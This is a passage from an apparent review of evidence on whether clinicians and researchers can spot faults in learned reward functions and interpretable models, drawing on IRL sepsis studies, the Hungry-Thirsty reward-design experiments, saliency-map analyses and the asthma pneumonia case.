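The explanation for the systolic pressure is plausible, because the model builds its curves from decision trees, which keep a curve flat beyond the last point where they split the data. The explanation would be easy to test by counting how many patients had such pressures or by fitting an additive model that does not use trees, but the paper reports neither check. For low oxygen, the paper gives no mechanism. If a reviewer can call any odd value an artefact, wrong rewards pass more often, and passing the review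 becomes weaker evidence that the rewards are correct.

Chang and colleagues don't report, in the paper or its supplement, asking a clinician to review either reward. They call the normal ranges on their graphs clinical guidelines, but the sources they cite in the supplement are mostly health websites for the general public, including Healthline, WebMD and the Mayo Clinic, and for one range, Wikipedia. These pages mostly describe healthy people, and doctors in intensive care may aim for different ranges.

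Some of the ranges also differ between the text and the supplement. The lower limit for mean blood pressure is 65 in one and 70 in the other. For urine output, the authors credit the additive curve with finding a threshold of 50, but their listed normal range starts at 400. Having two standards makes it easier for a curve to agree with one of them.

The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, may match its normal range only because of a mix-up of units. The authors write that the reward drops sharply at around 8, similar to the guideline, and they list a normal range of 2.1 to 8.5. The paper gives no units, but these limits fit millimoles per litre. American laboratories usually report milligrams per decilitre, which makes the same range about 6 to 24. If the hospital's records use that unit, a drop at 8 falls near the bottom of the normal range instead of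 the top.

How the results looked also influenced how the researchers prepared the data. They changed how they rescaled the measurements, partly because the new method gave "more meaningful results" than the one in the earlier study. They may have been right, since the change also reduced the influence of extreme values. But choosing a method partly for its results makes their plausibility weaker evidence, as it did when Ireddy and Kovalchuk adjusted a setting.

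The learned reward can also reflect patterns that come from neither the doctors nor the features. The method learns the reward by training a model to distinguish real patients' next states from those a simulator predicts. If the simulator rarely predicts very high lactate, for example, the model can use high lactate to recognise real patients and assign high lactate a higher reward, regardless of what the doctors wanted. Chang and colleagues warn that a poorly tuned simulator could make the results meaningless.

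Reviewers also can't object to something the graphs don't show. The learned reward covers only the patient's measurements, not drug doses, so it can reflect a doctor's wish to use less of a vasopressor only through the drug's effect on those measurements. This omission may be one reason the additive reward's policy gave higher doses than the doctors did.

### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label control tests whether a method produces sensible-looking results even when the data contain nothing to learn. Researchers randomly reassign the training labels, rerun the method and compare the results.

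*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* used this control on a reward for sepsis care. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and scored the course of treatment from 1 (a sudden death that might have been avoidable) to 5 (a good recovery). The reward model then learned to give higher totals to patients with higher scores. For the control, the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and learned the reward again. The table shows how patients' total rewards correlated with their outcomes.

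| Outcome | Real scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Days without organ support in the first week | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Time until shock resolved | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | 0.03 |
| Fluids given | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Vasopressors given | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| Condition at discharge | 0.59 | −0.02 |

When the scores are shuffled, no correlation is larger than 0.12 in either direction, so the learning procedure alone did not create the agreement. But some of the agreement comes from how the scores are defined. Scores of 1 and 2 mean the patient died, so a reward that fit the scores had to correlate with death.

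The researchers plotted the reward for each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses and judged the trade-offs clinically plausible, with high doses penalised in milder cases and moderate doses favoured in severe ones. They don't report making the same plots from the shuffled scores, so the control doesn't show whether those would have looked plausible too. If they had, the plausibility of the real plots would be weak evidence for the learned reward. Three clinicians checked the language model's scores for 150 summaries but didn't review the reward.

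This reward comes from scores rather than the doctors' choices, so it isn't an example of IRL. With IRL, the equivalent control would shuffle the treatments among patients. In a hypothetical example, doctors make 80 decisions about a drug that raises blood pressure by 10. They give it in 45 of the 50 cases where the patient's pressure is 55, and in three of the 30 where it is 85. Shuffling keeps the overall share of treated patients at 60% but removes the link between treatment and blood pressure.

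| | Real records | Shuffled records |
|---|---|---|
| Treated at a pressure of 55 | 90% | 60% |
| Treated at a pressure of 85 | 10% | 60% |
| Linear reward: weight per unit of pressure | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Curved reward: change from 55 to 65 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Curved reward: change from 85 to 95 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

These numbers come from a maximum-entropy model of a single choice, in which the log-odds of giving the drug equal the reward it adds. The linear weight depends only on how often the doctors gave the drug, so shuffling does not change it. A reviewer would approve of it in both cases, although treatment in the shuffled records is unrelated to the patient. The sign of the linear weight is therefore not evidence about which patients the doctors chose to treat. The bend in the curved reward is such evidence, because the reward rises and then falls in the real records but becomes a straight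 line after shuffling.

### Weights that failed a test

Bondade tested the weights in the Parkinson's typing study against a clinical measure that was not used to fit them. Before the fitting, Bondade used theories of movement to choose the features and to predict whether the speed weight would rise or fall as the disease worsened. The algorithm then fitted each person's weights from typing alone, and Bondade compared the fitted weights with the severity of patients' motor symptoms.

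Bondade merged the two almost identical features and also checked whether each weight helped predict severity beyond ordinary typing speed. A weight may correlate with severity only because both are related to slow typing. To test this, a researcher predicts severity from typing speed and the weight together. If chance could explain the weight's remaining contribution, the researcher has no good evidence that the weight carries information of its own.

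| Weight | Correlation with severity | After accounting for typing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.607 | still significant (p = 0.016) |
| Switching hands | −0.377 | not significant (p = 0.244) |
| Consistent rhythm | +0.164 | never significant (p = 0.300 before any adjustment) |

The weight for switching hands shows why this test is useful. A neurologist could easily accept that moving between hands becomes harder as Parkinson's gets worse, so a plausibility review would probably have passed the weight. Its correlation with severity was also significant on its own (p = 0.014). But it failed the test because typing speed could account for that correlation, which no one could have seen from the weight alone.

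Bondade left both failed weights in the model but stopped presenting them as markers of disease, and argued that their failure makes the speed weight more credible. It makes the speed weight only a little more credible because, as the paper concedes, the other two weights depend on noisier signals and might have failed even if they measured something real.

The speed weight may correlate with severity largely because of the chosen feature. The average gap between keystrokes, which requires no reward learning, had a correlation of 0.585 with severity, almost as strong as the weight's. Typing speed and the weight together explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in severity than typing speed alone (confidence interval 0.5 to 26). The weight was also stable when 31 people typed again weeks or months later (correlation 0.951), but a person's typing speed is probably stable too.

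None of these tests shows that the weight measures a preference. The model treats slow typing as a choice and has no term for what a person's fingers can do, so stiffness and a dislike of moving fast would look the same. The prediction made in advance also held only when Bondade sorted the gaps into bins.

### When the experts' choices are legitimate

Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, complained that researchers usually chose features ad hoc, without comparing alternatives or measuring their effect on the robot's task. They built software to make those comparisons and tested two IRL methods with several sets of features in large simulations, measuring performance both objectively and subjectively. The same approach would work for a plausibility review. If a reward learned with one set of features penalises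 passing close to people, and the penalty disappears with another reasonable set, the reviewer knows that the penalty depends on the choice of features.

The chosen features limit what a learned reward can express. *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim and Pineau, describes a system with separate modules for extracting features, learning the reward and planning the path. If the feature extraction module doesn't measure something, the learned reward cannot depend on it directly.

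The best defence of choosing features is that it is a legitimate way to use prior knowledge. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian-Robot Coordination*, Gonon and Billard (2023) added a feature for anticipated collisions because earlier studies suggested that pedestrians anticipate them. Ignoring those studies would not have made the result more objective. Restricting the features also removes much of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave about the reward.

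Under Bayes' rule, the knowledge used to choose the features belongs in the prior probability that the reward is right. Good features might raise that probability from 50% to 70% before anyone reviews the reward. If the reviewer then approves 90% of right rewards and 80% of wrong ones, her approval raises it only to 72%. It is a mistake to count the same knowledge twice, once when choosing the features and again when approving the result. If the design let wrong rewards look wrong, so that she approved only 20% of them, her approval would raise the probability to 91%.

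A surprising weight can be informative, provided that the researchers let the data determine it and it keeps its sign when they refit the model or change the other features. It is also more informative if the actions can affect the feature. Fluids and vasopressors act directly on blood pressure but have much less influence on bilirubin, so a strange weight on bilirubin is weak evidence of what the doctors wanted. A strange weight on blood pressure would be stronger evidence, once the researchers had considered all the blood pressure measurements together.

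If a result still surprises the expert after these checks, either the reward is wrong or the expert is mistaken about how doctors behave. The researchers can often find out which by testing what the weight predicts. Suppose a reward falls above a mean pressure of 90, while the expert believes that doctors don't mind pressures up to 100. If the reward is right, doctors should start to cut vasopressors at around 90, and the researchers can count how often they did so in records that weren't used to learn the reward. The researchers could have tested the intensivist's objection to the weight on creatinine in the same way, by comparing how much fluid doctors gave to patients with the same blood pressure but different creatinine levels.

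## Experiments that test reward reading against a known answer

Checking a weight against held-out records can show whether the weight is right, but not how often a reviewer would have judged it correctly. To measure that, researchers must know the right answer before the reviewer looks. They can in a small simulated task, where they can compute or train the policy that each reward leads to and measure how well it performs the task. Only a few studies have used this method to test how well people read rewards. Their readers were mostly machine-learning researchers and students, and none of the rewards came from inverse reinforcement learning.

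### Choosing the better of two rewards

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked them to pick the better one. All 11 had done research in the field, and three had used reinforcement learning at work.

The task was a game called Hungry-Thirsty, played on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

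Participants read the rules, took a short quiz and played the game. They then received video clips of 12 runs, along with a ranking of the runs that they were told came from a domain expert. For each pair of rewards, they chose the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. Each participant made four choices given only the rewards, and four more in each of two conditions with extra help. To decide which reward in a pair was better, the researchers trained agents on both, using three learning algorithms and many settings, and compared how long the agents avoided hunger.

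With the rewards alone, participants chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 (55%) got two or fewer of their four choices right, close to the 69% expected from guessing. But three got all four right, which would happen by luck in only about 3% of groups this size. The other eight averaged 52%. A few people could probably read these rewards, but most could not. Six participants spent more time in this condition than in the others and still did worse.

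The researchers' list of 12 pairs helps explain why. The table shows three of them, with the average number of steps agents spent without hunger after training. The best possible policy averages about 96 such steps.

| Pair | Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | better | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | 5 | 29.7 |
| A | worse | −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |
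| B | better | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 49.7 |
| B | worse | −0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | better | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 39.1 |
| C | worse | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 30.8 |

The two rewards in Pair C performed similarly. In the other 11 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for only one or two steps out of 200, while agents trained on the better reward avoided it for 30 to 52.

All the worse rewards look sensible. They score being both hungry and thirsty lowest, being neither highest, and thirst alone above hunger alone, as they should when the goal is to avoid hunger. In five of the 12 pairs, including pair A, the better reward scores thirst alone below hunger alone. A reader who checked only the order of the scores would have preferred the worse reward in all five.

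The important number is the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. In all 12 pairs, it is lower in the better reward function, and in 11 pairs it is positive in the worse one. A positive value rewards the agent for every step it spends in that state, and the easiest way to stay hungry but not thirsty is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

A plausibility review is harder than this test because the reviewer sees only one reward and has no other to compare it with. To apply the result to such a review, suppose that a reader's suspicion of right and wrong rewards follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A reader who chooses correctly in 65% of pairs would then flag about 61% of wrong rewards and 39% of right ones when judging rewards one at a time. If 30 of 100 rewards were wrong, she would pass about 12 wrong and 43 right. About 22% of the rewards she approved would be wrong,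 compared with 30% before the review.

These figures are rough because eleven people made only four choices each. Even if we treat the 44 choices as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 50% to 77%. The researchers also chose tricky pairs, favouring rewards that differed in scale or that ranked states by their immediate appeal, so the success rate might be higher for a random sample of rewards. But participants could see the expert's ranking and the videos in every condition, which is more help than most reviewers get.

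### A score for agreement with ranked runs

In the two conditions with extra help, participants saw a score for each reward, which Muslimani and colleagues call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the score alone, and 95% of the time when they also saw a plot comparing the expert's ranking with each reward's ranking. They rated the mental workload at about 1.9 on a seven-point scale with the score and 3.2 without it.

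The score measures how well two rankings of the same runs agree. A person ranks the runs from best to worst, and the reward ranks them by their total reward. For every pair of runs, the researcher checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order, and then computes a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

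Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a driving reward that gives a safe trip 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. They add a risky option with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the person's ranking differs from the reward's on only one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

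The crash penalty in this reward is too small, but someone reading the reward would see nothing wrong with it. The signs and the order of the three outcomes are right, and the penalty is five times the size of the reward for a safe trip. With a penalty of exactly −90, the risky option has an expected reward of 0 and ties with staying parked, which raises the score to 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. With any larger penalty, the score is 1.

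The rise from 65% to 93% is weaker evidence about experts than it seems, because no expert ranked the 12 runs. The researchers ranked them by the number of steps without hunger, the same measure they used to decide which reward in each pair was better. A participant could therefore succeed by choosing the reward with the higher score, without reading either reward. A clinician's ranking of patients would contain mistakes, and the researchers warn that a ranking that doesn't reflect the expert's actual beliefs could mislead people who use the score.

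The number of runs also affects how reliable the scores are. Across many random samples, scores from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 runs, and with 25 runs the average rose to 0.93. An expert can manage to rank 12 runs, which gives the order of all 66 pairs, but the study's timings did not include producing the ranking.

The runs also need to start from the same situation. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the ranking of runs only if they have the same distribution of starting states, even though it never changes the best policy in an endless task. Suppose one patient's stay has a total reward of 3 and starts in a state with a potential of 5, while another's has a total reward of 1 and starts at a potential of 0. Shaping subtracts the starting potential, so the totals become −2 and 1 and the order flips. Patients rarely arrive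 in the same condition, so a clinician's ranking would have to compare different courses of treatment for similar patients.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the score from tuning rewards to learning them. If researchers train a reward to agree with an expert's ranking, a high score on that ranking is no longer evidence that the reward is right, so they need a new ranking to test it.

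### Rewards that their writers believed in

Muslimani and colleagues took most of their rewards from an earlier study of the same game, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). That study gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to produce the best agent they could. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the rest were a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates. Participants wrote a reward, chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents before submitting. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus, so everyone had a reason to submit a reward they believed in.

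The researchers could check each reward exactly by computing the best policy for it and testing whether that policy avoided hunger for as long as the best policy for the true goal. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants' rewards (83%) passed, but only 14 (47%) passed with them in opposite corners.

Sixteen of 30 practitioners submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, for a game whose reward had four numbers to choose. They had written the reward, watched agents learn from it and could have changed it. The result shows how often people with relevant training can be satisfied with a wrong reward, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 70%. It isn't a hit rate in the usual sense, because nobody asked them to judge rewards they might reject.

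Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and sorted what they said into themes. Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was relative to the others. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that drinking mattered more than eating. The resulting reward was −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and 1 for neither. Under that reward, the best policy is to keep drinking forever. When the food is nine steps away, an agent that has just drunk has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before getting thirsty again, and it receives −1 for every step it is both hungry and thirsty. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps.

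Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One who did warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet the paper's example of that participant's work gives that state a reward of 0.5 and fails when the food and water are far apart.

A clinician reading a list of weights naturally judges how good each state is, asking whether higher blood pressure is better and whether lower lactate is better. This can catch a reversed sign, but not a reward that ranks every state correctly and still gives so much for a mediocre state that the best policy is to stay there. The ventilator reward that Yu and colleagues learned may be a medical example of this problem, since its largest weight, as printed, rewards every additional hour on the ventilator.

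Watching agents learn did not reliably correct these mistakes. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per game, averaged over training, for one that gave about 0.2 with the same algorithm.

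Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a tau-b of 0.07). How well a reward trains an agent therefore depends heavily on the training setup. This also affects the 65% result, because Muslimani and colleagues trained agents to decide which reward was better. They averaged over three algorithms to reduce the problem, but some of their "wrong" rewards may have been hard to learn from rather than wrong about the goal. Booth and colleagues' exact check of the participants' final rewards avoids this problem.

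### Understanding a reward and judging it

A reviewer has to understand what behaviour a reward favours before she can tell whether the reward is wrong. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four ways to measure this understanding when the researchers know the reward. In the first two, a person describes the reward in their own words, or picks the relevant features from a list and weighs them. In the other two, the person chooses the best of several runs or demonstrates the best run. A demonstration's score is its reward divided by the best possible reward, so a route worth 15 when the best is worth 20 scores 0.75.

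Feature tests compare a person's ranking of the weights with the true one. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, break each ranking into pairwise comparisons and divide the number that appear in both rankings by the number that appear in either. Suppose the true order of importance is pressure, lactate, urine output, and the person believes it is pressure, urine output, lactate. Each order contains three comparisons. Two appear in both orders and four appear in at least one, so this single swap lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

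*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans* only planned its experiments, but *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports similar ones. When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found the work harder. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Combining features into broader concepts was the most effective of the other approaches, and it also reduced the workload when there were many features.

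That is fairly encouraging for anyone who shows a clinician a short table of weights, and less so for rewards like the one from Chang and colleagues, which has 29 curves. But knowing the weights and knowing what behaviour they lead to seem to be separate skills. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of agreement between a person's reward and a machine's, and a statistical analysis separated them into two components, one for the features and their weights and one for the resulting behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, simplified explanations that lost more information about the reward were associated with a poorer understanding of the features in both tasks. They were associated with a poorer understanding of the behaviour in a navigation task, but not in a task about collecting coloured samples, where the explanations were harder to visualise.

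A participant in Muslimani and colleagues' study described the same gap, writing that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". A clinician may therefore repeat every weight correctly and agree with each one without foreseeing that the policy will withhold a drug.

None of Sanneman's measures records whether anyone noticed a fault. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) comes a little closer to testing this. In that experiment, 124 people without expertise in AI studied an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action. Because of a bug, the agent had learned to expect penalties for attacking friendly units, which the researchers called paranoia. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If the four groups were equal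 in size, about 62 people saw the bars, so roughly 13% of them reported the bug.

This low figure may not be a fair hit rate. The questionnaire asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions, and people who aren't looking for faults will mention fewer of them. The readers were also novices. Even so, many plausibility reviews ask a similarly open question, whether a reward "makes sense", without telling the reviewer that something may be wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* suggests that most readers may not mention a visible fault when asked such a question.

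### Odd rewards that still worked

A neural network reward that takes in images has no weights that a reviewer can interpret by reading them. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied what such rewards respond to. They trained each network to predict the true reward directly from recordings of an expert policy. This should be easier than inferring a reward from behaviour, as IRL does, so the faults they found are likely to be at least as common in IRL.

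They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. When a map suggested what the network was doing, they tested the idea by making artificial images and checking whether the output changed as expected.

In one environment, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal block that could be in either of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network received one image from before each move and one from after it. To compute the true reward, it would have to find the goal in the first image and the agent in the second, but the saliency map showed that it mostly used the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was checking whether a goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block when it reaches the goal.

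Tests on artificial images confirmed the guess. When the image contained no goal, the network's output was close to 1, as if the agent had succeeded. The output was close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them, and negative when there were many goals.

The researchers then trained agents on this reward in the original grid and in a new one with goals in both corners. In each grid, the agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the two-goal grid, the network's output was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

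A reviewer who flagged this reward could be right or wrong, depending on where people will use it, which the reviewer usually can't tell from a map or a table. In the two grids that Michaud and colleagues tried, the reward led to the right behaviour, so flagging it would be a false alarm. They also describe a grid with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. There the reward would send the agent straight to that object, so flagging it would be a hit.

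A similar puzzle appeared in Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the network responded mostly to the ball's position. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, it responded mostly to the score display. The *Seaquest* display changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network could predict the reward by detecting that change. In *Breakout*, the score display updates one step too late to be useful.

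A reviewer would approve of the *Breakout* reward and reject the *Seaquest* one. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score display, the *Breakout* network's output stayed the same and the *Seaquest* network's became noisy, as the reviewer would have predicted. But the results of agents trained on these rewards did not match the reviewer's judgment.

| Game | Score after training on the true reward | Score after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
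|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| *Breakout*, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| *Seaquest*, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| *Seaquest*, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Relative to the true reward, agents trained on the sensible-looking reward did no better than agents trained on the absurd one. Hiding the score in *Seaquest* did not reduce the learned reward's performance relative to the true reward, though the network relied on the score most. The games differ too much for a close comparison, and the paper gives a single figure for each case. Michaud and colleagues call the *Seaquest* result with the score hidden "somewhat comparable" to that of an agent trained with the score shown (540 and 712, respectively, with the learned reward). Agents trained on any of the four learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward, even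 where the saliency map looked right.

The researchers conclude that saliency maps highlight many changes that don't matter for behaviour. They also warn that their methods may miss real problems and so could give people "a false sense of security". Finding nothing strange in a map is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Michaud and colleagues were the only readers of the maps, and they knew the true rewards. The gridworld network surprised them because they could compare it with the code that computed the real reward. A clinician or engineer reading an IRL result has no known reward to compare it with, but could meet the same kind of error. The paper gives the example of a reward learned from driving that values braking when the dashboard brake light is on. This reward fits every recording because the light comes on whenever a driver brakes, but the light isn't why drivers brake.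 Testing it on more recordings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

### What this means for clinicians and roboticists

Clinicians probably start at a disadvantage to the practitioners in these studies, who had played a game whose rules fit in one paragraph and had studied how agents turn rewards into behaviour. A clinician knows far more about her patients than any simulator captures, but she usually has no training in how rewards add up over a patient's stay, and the effects of treatment are much less certain than the rules of a game.

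However, faults in rewards learned by IRL may be easier to see. People wrote the bad rewards in Hungry-Thirsty and tried to make them sensible, so they look sensible. IRL doesn't favor sensible-looking rewards, and it can produce one like the linear reward from Chang and colleagues, in which 10 of 16 signs went against clinical expectation. Reviewers may catch such reversals more often than 65% suggests, and wrong trade-offs, such as a crash penalty that is too small, less often. Once researchers restrict the signs or discard results that look strange, the remaining faults are mostly wrong trade-offs.

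If every cell in a cost map has a positive cost and the vehicle has to reach a goal, it cannot gain by standing still, as the agent at the water does. Engineers who review such maps can worry less about this failure, but the maps can still contain wrong trade-offs, such as a cost for grass that is only slightly too low.

The field still lacks a test in which experts read rewards learned by IRL and the researchers know the true reward. Chang and colleagues came close with their sepsis simulation, but they didn't report showing the results to clinicians. A researcher could use a similar simulator to generate records and fit many rewards to them, some under good conditions and some with a wrong discount factor or a hidden measurement. Scoring each fitted reward's best policy under the true reward would show which fitted rewards were wrong. Clinicians would then judge the fitted rewards without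 knowing the scores.

The true rewards would have to be ones that a doctor might plausibly hold. Otherwise clinicians would flag accurately learned rewards for being medically absurd, as they surely would with the simulated reward for low blood pressure and high blood sugar. Some clinicians could read the raw weights, others could read versions simplified by Jenner and Gleave's method, and others could rank simulated patients. Comparing the groups would show whether either alternative to raw weights helps. About 100 independent judgements of wrong rewards would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, and a similar number for correct rewards would be enough to estimate the false alarm rate as precisely.

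## How well experts spot faults in other interpretable models

Researchers have tested people far more often on models that predict an outcome, such as a patient's death or the price of an apartment, than on inferred rewards. The two are often displayed the same way. A risk model can be a list of weights or one curve per feature, like the rewards that Chang and colleagues fitted. In some studies of predictive models, researchers planted faults, so we can count how many people found them.

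### The asthma rule

The best-known success comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died.

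To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 11% of ordinary patients die, and 20% of asthmatics would die without intensive care but only 7% die with it. Based on the recorded death rates of 7% and 11%, a fitted model would give asthma a weight of about −0.5 on the log-odds scale. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to send home would send asthmatics home, and 20% of them would die.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. The rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the same pattern in one of its 56 terms, most of which were shown as simple graphs.

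Caruana and colleagues do not state who noticed the rule or worked out its cause, so it may not have been a doctor. They thank two physicians for help with the data and the model.

The asthma fault was very easy to catch. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature with its own rule, so a reader could judge it without considering other features. Everyone involved knew that asthma should raise the risk, but the rule lowered it.

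Similar faults went unnoticed for much longer. The newer model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated. According to a later AAAS conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project missed the chest pain pattern because its rule-based system never produced a rule about it. The project also had a logistic regression, which gave asthma a protective weight. If it gave the other two conditions protective weights as well, nobody flagged them.

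The asthma case is good evidence that clinicians would catch a reversed sign on a reward weight, such as the coma-scale weight in Chang and colleagues' linear reward, but much weaker evidence that they would catch wrong trade-offs.

### Reading a curve and judging it

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether doctors can review such a model. They trained one on MIMIC-III, the database behind several of the learned rewards, to predict deaths in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Twelve doctors from one German hospital department watched a ten-minute video and then studied eight parts of the model, four of them curves for a single feature and four heat maps for a pair of features. A team that included two doctors had chosen the parts so that half followed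 medical knowledge and half went against it.

The doctors first marked statements about each display as true or false, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% of 360 answers right. Guessing would get half right, so this is what we would expect if they knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Their median rating of their own understanding was "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels. They had more trouble with complicated shapes, weak effects, outliers and ranges of uneven width, which additive rewards often have too.

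Hegselmann and colleagues then asked the doctors whether they would include each part in the final model, which is very close to a plausibility review. The doctors disagreed about which parts went against medical knowledge and should be left out, even though they worked in the same department and looked at the same displays. The researchers had expected this, because the question leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A colleague of the intensivist who reviewed Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward might likewise have objected to something else.

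Doctors seem to agree more when they judge specific treatments. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, three doctors designed six simulated sepsis patients and labelled the AI's recommendations as safe or unsafe. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors, the two groups agreed 93% of the time. These were typical cases, so doctors would probably agree less on unusual ones. Still, the result suggests that a clinician could judge a learned reward more reliably from the doses its policy recommends than from the reward's curves.

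### How many planted faults people find

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a dataset about people's incomes, a trained model and a tool that showed how each feature affected the predictions. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The researchers had built in six common problems and asked a question related to each. They counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

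| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | replaced the age of 10% of high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | grouped weekly working hours into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
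| Old data | asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. This overstates their performance, because the questions for the last two rows nearly reveal the problem. For the four problems hidden in the data, participants found the problem in 11 of 44 attempts, or 25%. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 40%. Participants nonetheless rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

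This 25% is the closest figure in these studies to a hit rate for reviewers of a readable model. It may underestimate how well clinicians would do, since they know far more about blood pressure than a data scientist knows about the incomes of federal employees. But the participants could explore the data and run their own tests, which a clinician looking at a printed table cannot do. A false alarm rate can't be calculated because every participant received the faulty data.

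Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score axis meant on the graph for a single feature, and nearly half did not understand it at all. Explaining an axis is harder than marking statements as true or false, so this result is compatible with the doctors' 83%. But it suggests that some reviewers who call a reward curve sensible could not explain what its height means.

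### Faults that people do not act on

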